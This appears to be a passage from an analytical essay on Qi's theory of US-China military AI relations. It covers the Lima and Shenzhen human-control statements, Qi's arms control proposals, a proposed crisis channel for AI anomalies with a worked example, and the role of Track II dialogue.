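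*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, which analyses 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022, provides some independent evidence about Chinese motives. Interest in military AI grew rapidly in 2015–16, after Washington announced its "Third Offset" strategy, which many Chinese strategists saw as a plan to use AI to keep or widen America's military lead. The success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, added to the alarm. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA National Defence University warned that a military which fell behind in intelligentization might never catch up, because it might not have time during a war.

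This supports Qi's account of fear and imitation. But the Chinese writers mostly discussed catching up with the United States rather than overtaking it, which is closer to an ordinary security dilemma than to the worse version he describes. The evidence is limited because the sample includes only articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles, so it probably favours enthusiasts. It also doesn't represent official policy. Also, a country that is behind will talk about catching up whatever it plans to do afterwards.

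### Does identifiability explain the pattern?

Published responses to Qi's 2025 theory are hard to find. The objections below come from comparing the theory with Qi's own cases, except where a source is cited.

Those cases illustrate the theory but do not test it statistically. Qi chose each one because it was typical of its category, so they were unlikely to contradict him. He goes too far when he writes that they support the framework's validity. A test would need many AI applications and many pairs of states, chosen without regard to relations between the states.

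Qi treats the two variables as having no obvious inherent link. That is doubtful, because it is hard to judge the severity of a risk that nobody has recognised. Severe dangers also attract more testing, which makes them easier to identify. The table is still useful as long as the variables can vary separately, and Qi finds plausible examples for all four combinations.

A bigger problem is that Qi describes what makes a risk identifiable but provides no scale for scoring it. AI in a nuclear system may be opaque, interact with many other systems and inform decisions made under extreme pressure. By his description, this should make its risks hard to identify, yet he places nuclear weapons among the cases where risks are easy to identify. His main evidence seems to be that governments and experts agree about the danger, but agreement is part of what his theory is supposed to explain.

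Engineers could avoid this circularity by rating how easily each application's risks can be identified, without considering the diplomacy. For example, they might plant faults in different systems and measure how many the testers find. Without such a measure, the theory is very hard to refute, because if two rivals stop racing and begin to cooperate, Qi can always say that the risk became easier to identify.

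The theory also leaves out whether the states were already friends. Qi mentions that the United States cooperates on military AI much more closely with its Five Eyes partners (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) than with other allies. One of his examples of racing is joint all-domain command and control, and he cites American trials of it, some of them with allies. AI for command is high-risk and hard to identify no matter which states share it, so the table implies that these allies should race each other, but they don't, presumably because they aren't afraid of each other.

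Identifiability may still help explain differences within a rivalry, such as why Beijing and Washington can agree on nuclear launch but not on drones. That is a narrower theory than Qi's, although he says that risk alone can't fully explain AI relations.

### One nuclear system in two categories

Qi classes nuclear weapons as an area for joint regulation, but military AI for command and decision-making as an area where China and the United States race. Nuclear command and control falls into both categories.

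The conflict disappears if the table sorts functions instead of weapons. The danger of a machine launching a missile on its own authority is easy to name, and a rule can forbid it. Listing everything that could go wrong when AI filters warnings or ranks a president's options is much harder. The table would then put the launch decision under regulation and much of the process before it under racing.

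Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposes a similar division in the report by Xiao and colleagues. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and wants the two countries to look for risks at each step of deployment and decision-making. His view fits the Lima statement, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and so leaves out most of the places where Qi expects AI to enter the system.

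The nuclear case may be a poor guide to other kinds of AI. In the same issue as Qi's article, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) warn that comparisons with nuclear technology hide differences in how AI works and affects security. They add that a Cold War framework can oversimplify the world and neglect other actors. They weren't replying to Qi, but their warning applies to any attempt to generalise from Lima.

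### Was the Lima statement cheap?

A simpler explanation for the Lima statement is that both governments gave up very little by agreeing to it. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported a prediction by Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, that any agreement with China would be "low-hanging fruit". Sullivan acknowledges in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the statement may sound like that.

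The Lima agreement required little change in US policy. An American official had already said that keeping autonomous systems away from nuclear launch decisions was long-standing policy, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. A national security memo issued the month before Lima also prohibited using AI to get around existing launch procedures.

Beijing's position is less clear. The White House had disclosed that China refused to make this commitment, and GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that it resisted a public declaration until Lima. This suggests that Chinese leaders saw some disadvantage in the statement, but they may have had no plan to automate a launch and held back for diplomatic reasons, such as avoiding a precedent or getting something in return.

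The two presidents' statement at Lima also avoided the hardest problem, because it set out a principle without any means of checking compliance. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* had warned that low trust and the difficulty of verification could delay a shared view on keeping autonomy out of nuclear command. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* points out that the statement isn't binding.

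According to the same analysis, an agreement on nuclear weapons would be far easier to reach than one on other autonomous weapons. Qi's theory can explain this, because the risks of other autonomous weapons are harder to identify. Another possible explanation is that the two governments would give up little by making the nuclear promise, since neither seems to want a machine that launches nuclear missiles, while both want better drones.

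A more recent agreement helps to distinguish between the two explanations. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Xi and President Trump had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers far more than nuclear weapons, including areas where Qi's theory predicts racing. If the two governments cooperate when it means giving up little, a broad promise is unsurprising as long as it stays vague, as this one has so far. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how it will work. If they turn it into rules that limit weapons they want, that explanation will no longer fit. Qi would then have to show that the risks of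 those weapons had become easier to identify before the agreement.

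## Arms control proposals and unofficial dialogue

General promises of human control, such as those from Lima and Shenzhen, don't specify what either military should do differently. Qi has been suggesting answers since 2021. His early list included bans on certain kinds of attack, but his 2026 essay includes none, and its most specific idea is a channel for quickly finding out what has gone wrong.

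### The 2021 proposals

In his essay for the volume edited by Kim, Qi sorted his proposals by feasibility. The immediate steps were mostly talks among diplomats, military leaders, AI researchers and scholars. They would discuss how AI will change armed forces, how existing international law limits it, and what it means that private companies develop much of the technology. They would also compare fail-safe mechanisms, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and look for ways to stop AI-driven cyberattacks from escalating a crisis. In the article that followed, Qi added that the two countries should share definitions of key ideas instead of competing over them.

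The steps that would limit weapons were in a separate group, which Qi described as "not feasible at present" in the essay and "currently low in feasibility" in the article. He wanted the two countries to:

- exchange their AI strategies and doctrines;
- limit the deployment of AI weapons in sensitive areas;
- show restraint in using AI for strategic command, above all nuclear command;
- prohibit attacks on nuclear command systems and the sensors and networks that serve them;
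- prevent the use of autonomous weapons against missile submarines, intercontinental missiles and other strategic forces.

The Lima statement on nuclear launch decisions completed a small part of the third step. The rest, restraint in warning and planning systems, is still missing.

Qi wants a ban on attacking nuclear command systems, and Kim lists such a rule, which would also cover cyber intrusions, among the recommendations that many contributors to the volume support. But a country can only spare systems that it can recognise as nuclear. Lora Saalman, who wrote the American essay on AI for the same volume, notes that China mixes nuclear and conventional systems partly to deter attacks on them. To benefit from the ban, China would have to reveal which command posts and networks serve its nuclear forces, or ask the United States to spare a large part of China's conventional command system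 in a war. The first option would remove some of the ambiguity that protects China's systems, and the Pentagon would be unlikely to accept the second.

The ban on using autonomous weapons against strategic forces would not stop AI from being used to find hidden missiles, which is Qi's main nuclear concern. An unarmed underwater drone could still follow a Chinese submarine and report its position, and a crewed American submarine could then fire the torpedo. Both countries could obey the ban while China's second-strike capability shrank. Limits on AI weapons in sensitive areas would address this danger better, but only if they also covered unarmed sensors.

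In the article, Qi also suggests using AI to monitor compliance with arms control agreements, as Saalman does. But software that can count mobile launchers for an inspector can also locate them for an attacker, so a country that depends on concealment would have good reason to refuse such monitoring.

### What changed by 2026

In the 2026 essay, Qi proposes regular communication about military AI, possible codes of conduct and, perhaps later, a limited exchange of testing methods and safety information. He also wants the two governments to treat military AI as a core security issue on a par with nuclear weapons. The essay does not mention either ban.

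Not all of Qi's Chinese colleagues would start there. In the report by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao advises the two governments to build on principles they already share and not to rush into substantive military talks. He would ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the rule on human control of nuclear weapons, then take it to the United Nations. Sun's plan is easier to begin because it extends an existing text, but Qi's would do more about accidents outside the nuclear field, where the two militaries are more likely to encounter each other.

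Qi also proposes that China and the United States work through the UN or the five permanent members of the Security Council (the P5), possibly with other states. They could at least support a principle that armed forces should use AI-enabled weapons "only under certain conditions and in certain ways". He concedes that this principle might lack operational benchmarks. Because the conditions are unspecified, any government could sign it without changing anything.

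Qi's essay cites a Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. China could agree to the same requirement. Named officials would then have to carry out the reviews, though outsiders still couldn't check how strict they were.

Beijing has become more interested in such questions, at least in its official documents. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang (2026) notes that China's November 2025 arms control white paper was the first with a chapter on governing outer space, cyberspace and AI, and takes this as a sign that China will be more active in arms control.

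### A channel for anomalies

The most original proposal in the 2026 essay is a crisis channel with a deliberately narrow purpose. The two sides would use it to establish whether a dangerous AI-related anomaly is real, local, degraded, spoofed (faked by someone feeding false data into a system) or spreading, and would leave blame for later. Qi suggests a short message template with five kinds of information.

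Suppose that at 02:10 twelve Chinese AI-piloted patrol boats turn towards an American destroyer ten nautical miles away. Nobody in Beijing gave the order. At 02:18 China sends this message:

| Template entry | Content of the invented message |
| --- | --- |
| Time window | Began at 02:10 and is continuing |
| Affected sector | Twelve uncrewed boats in one area; no other forces |
| Confidence in attribution | Low; software fault or outside interference |
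| Signs of spoofing | Boats' navigation data is 8 km off their radar positions |
| Containment steps | Stop order sent to all; nine boats have stopped, three have not responded |

The message gives the American captain another explanation for what looks like a coordinated attack. More importantly, the captain can check it, because the destroyer's radar can show whether nine boats have really stopped.

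This matters because an attacker might send the same message to gain time. Suppose the captain starts with a 20% belief that this is an attack. China would send such a message in 90% of accidents and, as a trick, in 60% of attacks. The message alone then lowers the chance of an attack only from 20% to about 14%:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14

Suppose the captain also sees most of the boats stop, which would happen in 90% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. The chance of an attack then falls to about 2%. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. Between rivals who distrust each other, the most useful entry in Qi's template is the one the receiver can verify.

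Time is a harder constraint. At 30 knots the boats need 20 minutes to reach the destroyer, so they would arrive at 02:30. If the warning takes four minutes to reach the ship from Beijing, the captain has eight minutes left. If the boats had started three nautical miles away, they would have arrived at 02:16, before Beijing sent anything. The channel would therefore need staff who can send a message without waiting for political approval, and a direct link to commanders at sea.

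Secrecy could also defeat it. If China reported the navigation error, the US Navy would learn how to mislead Chinese boats. Officers might leave that entry blank or delay the message while they argued about it. They might also not know what caused the error, since a software fault in an opaque system can be hard to tell from sabotage.

All of these problems are worse for nuclear forces. Suppose China's early-warning software reports incoming missiles and its operators suspect an error. To ask Washington about it, Beijing would have to reveal that its warning system might be unreliable, which would be useful to an attacker. Washington would deny an attack whether or not one was under way. Beijing would have no boats to watch, and unless another kind of sensor contradicted the alarm, it could be sure the alarm was false only when no missiles landed about half an hour later. Both governments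 also remain opaque about the role of AI in their nuclear command systems, according to Mennesson and Harjani (2025) in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

Political disputes might close the channel before anyone needed it. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations recalls in Kim's volume that China cancelled a military dialogue after American prosecutors charged five alleged Chinese military hackers in May 2014. He adds that such talks are most needed when tensions are highest.

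Qi's channel would probably work best for slow, local incidents involving conventional forces, where the sender can safely be frank and the receiver can check the message. Such incidents could still start a war, so the channel is worth having. It would help little with a false nuclear alarm and not at all with AI that can actually find hidden missiles.

### Hotlines and the nuclear analogy

Qi cites the hotlines and arms control agreements of the United States and the Soviet Union as a model. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University recounts the hotline's history in the report by Xiao and colleagues. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one critical message from the Soviet leader Khrushchev to President Kennedy took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and first used it formally in the Six-Day War of 1967. In Dong's view, the hotline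 settled none of the big Cold War disputes but more than once gave leaders a few hours to think. She wants a similar pause for AI-made disinformation, so that governments can consult each other before responding to a fake video. Her proposal is closer to the old hotline than Qi's is, because a scandal over a video develops over hours, while an anomaly such as a runaway boat may leave only minutes to respond.

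Researchers in this field often draw lessons from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that do so explicitly. Su and Jia think much of this is a trap, for three reasons.

One is how the technologies spread. Nuclear technology came out of secret, tightly controlled laboratories, whereas AI depends much more on open research and has uses almost everywhere. Su and Jia borrow a comparison from Denis Hayes, who organised the first Earth Day in 1970. Hayes thought nuclear power required central control but solar power suited loose self-organisation. Su and Jia place AI nearer to solar power.

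Su and Jia also write that nuclear regulators know what the dangers are but not where they will turn up, while AI regulators and developers share a "common ignorance" (共同无知) of both. Finally, they object to treating China and the United States as a new Soviet–American pair, because the two Cold War blocs had almost no economic ties and other countries matter more now than they did then.

The best defence of Qi's proposal is that it borrows very little from nuclear arms control. The points about openness and spread count against an AI version of the nuclear non-proliferation system, which is meant to keep a technology in few hands. A hotline restricts no technology and requires only two governments that could misread each other and don't want to fight by mistake. If nobody can list the dangers of AI in advance, a way to ask questions during an incident becomes more valuable. McNamara's *Nuclear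 arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* supports this selective borrowing, since it finds both irrelevant and valuable parallels in the history of arms control.

The objection about other countries is harder to answer. In the South China Sea, the ship in the boats' path might be Philippine, and a message to Washington would then have to reach Manila within minutes. The five permanent members of the Security Council are also only the early nuclear powers, which leaves out India and Pakistan. Qi's phrase "Permanent Five Plus" leaves room for them, but he doesn't say who would join.

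### Qi's part in unofficial talks

Qi wants both governments to encourage Track II dialogue, talks between scholars, former officials and other experts who do not formally represent their governments. This proposal draws on the idea of an expert community, which scholars call an epistemic community. Officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem need advice, and experts who already agree across borders can give rival governments the same advice. Qi and Kamnerdrat applied the concept to military AI in *How Epistemic Community Shapes Global Governance of AI in Military Domain*, published in *The Chinese Journal of International Politics* in 2025.

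Qi takes part in such talks himself. The best-documented case after the 2020 workshops is a visit to Geneva from 15 to 19 June 2026. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University (CISS, 2026) lists him in its delegation of seven, along with a specialist in military law and a former professor at the National Defense University. The delegation joined UN consultations on military AI and a conference organised by the UN's disarmament research institute. On 17 June it held separate Track II meetings with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. CISS describes only the general topics, not Qi's own contribution. He also sat on a panel about responsible AI governance at a symposium that CISS hosted.

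The meeting with Brookings was part of a dialogue on AI and security that Brookings and CISS have run since October 2019, with 14 rounds by June 2026. The two institutions have issued three reports on AI terminology, which offer the sort of shared definitions Qi asked for in 2021. Members of the two delegations have also written together, for example with Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

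### Has Track II changed policy?

In 2021 Qi wrote that the two governments were hearing the experts' voices. By 2026 he was claiming that Track II dialogues "have had tangible policy impact", but he gives no example. As a participant, he is well placed to know of one, but he also has an interest in the dialogues being seen as effective.

The Lima statement is the most obvious official commitment that expert proposals may have influenced. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* recalls an earlier fear that AI would soon be making nuclear launch decisions or be closely involved in them, and finds it striking that the US and Chinese presidents promised human control only a few years later. Experts had already proposed the idea. In Kim's volume, three and a half years before Lima, Saalman recommended official talks on keeping human control over nuclear command,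 and parallel statements by the two governments on AI in nuclear policy.

But the order of events doesn't show that the experts caused the statement. Human control over nuclear launch was long-standing American policy, so Washington didn't need the Track II dialogue to suggest it. The experts may have had more influence in Beijing, which had resisted a public commitment. Showing this would require evidence such as an official's recollection of where the wording came from, or a Chinese memo that cites the dialogue.

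Officials can also influence the experts. At the UN consultations in Geneva, CISS's deputy director, Xiao Qian, gave a presentation on the basic concepts of military AI. By CISS's account, she drew on Chinese policy documents and official positions, and China's disarmament ambassador briefed the delegation on the government's views. The presentation may therefore have brought government positions, as well as the terminology project's work, to an official forum. CISS also does commissioned research for the foreign ministry. These ties give its experts access to officials, but they make it hard to tell whether the experts are shaping policy or explaining it to foreigners.

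Experts had similar access to officials in a separate process. Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) describes four meetings, held from 2022 to 2024, where experts from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council focused on AI in nuclear command. The organisers also consulted the five countries' disarmament ambassadors. This shows that diplomats were listening, which is closer to Qi's 2021 claim than to his 2026 one.

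Others with experience of these talks claim less for them than Qi does. Xiao values them for reducing misunderstanding, and Sun for building a consensus that can eventually support official talks. Sullivan calls Track II valuable but no substitute for direct talks between governments. Qi partly agrees, since his next step is to "break through bureaucratic barriers" so that the experts' findings inform military decisions, which suggests that they don't yet do so regularly.

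### Official talks

The two governments first met for an official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. After Trump returned to office, he and Xi met in Busan in 2025, and both sides said they would continue to cooperate on AI. When they met in Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which Xiao and colleagues describe as a resumption of the earlier one.

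The developments that followed over the summer seem to have had little to do with Qi's main subject. In August, Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), said in GCSP's *Can Wisdom Triumph Over Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) that China and the United States were "apparently exploring guardrails". He was referring particularly to keeping the most advanced models away from malign actors, which is easier for two rivals to discuss because the threat comes from third parties.

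In the Shenzhen agreement of November 2026, the leaders returned to the subject of relations between their own forces. Qi's channel would be a practical first step in carrying out the agreement, but the two governments would first have to choose the offices it would connect, decide which anomalies require a message, and let duty officers send one without asking permission.
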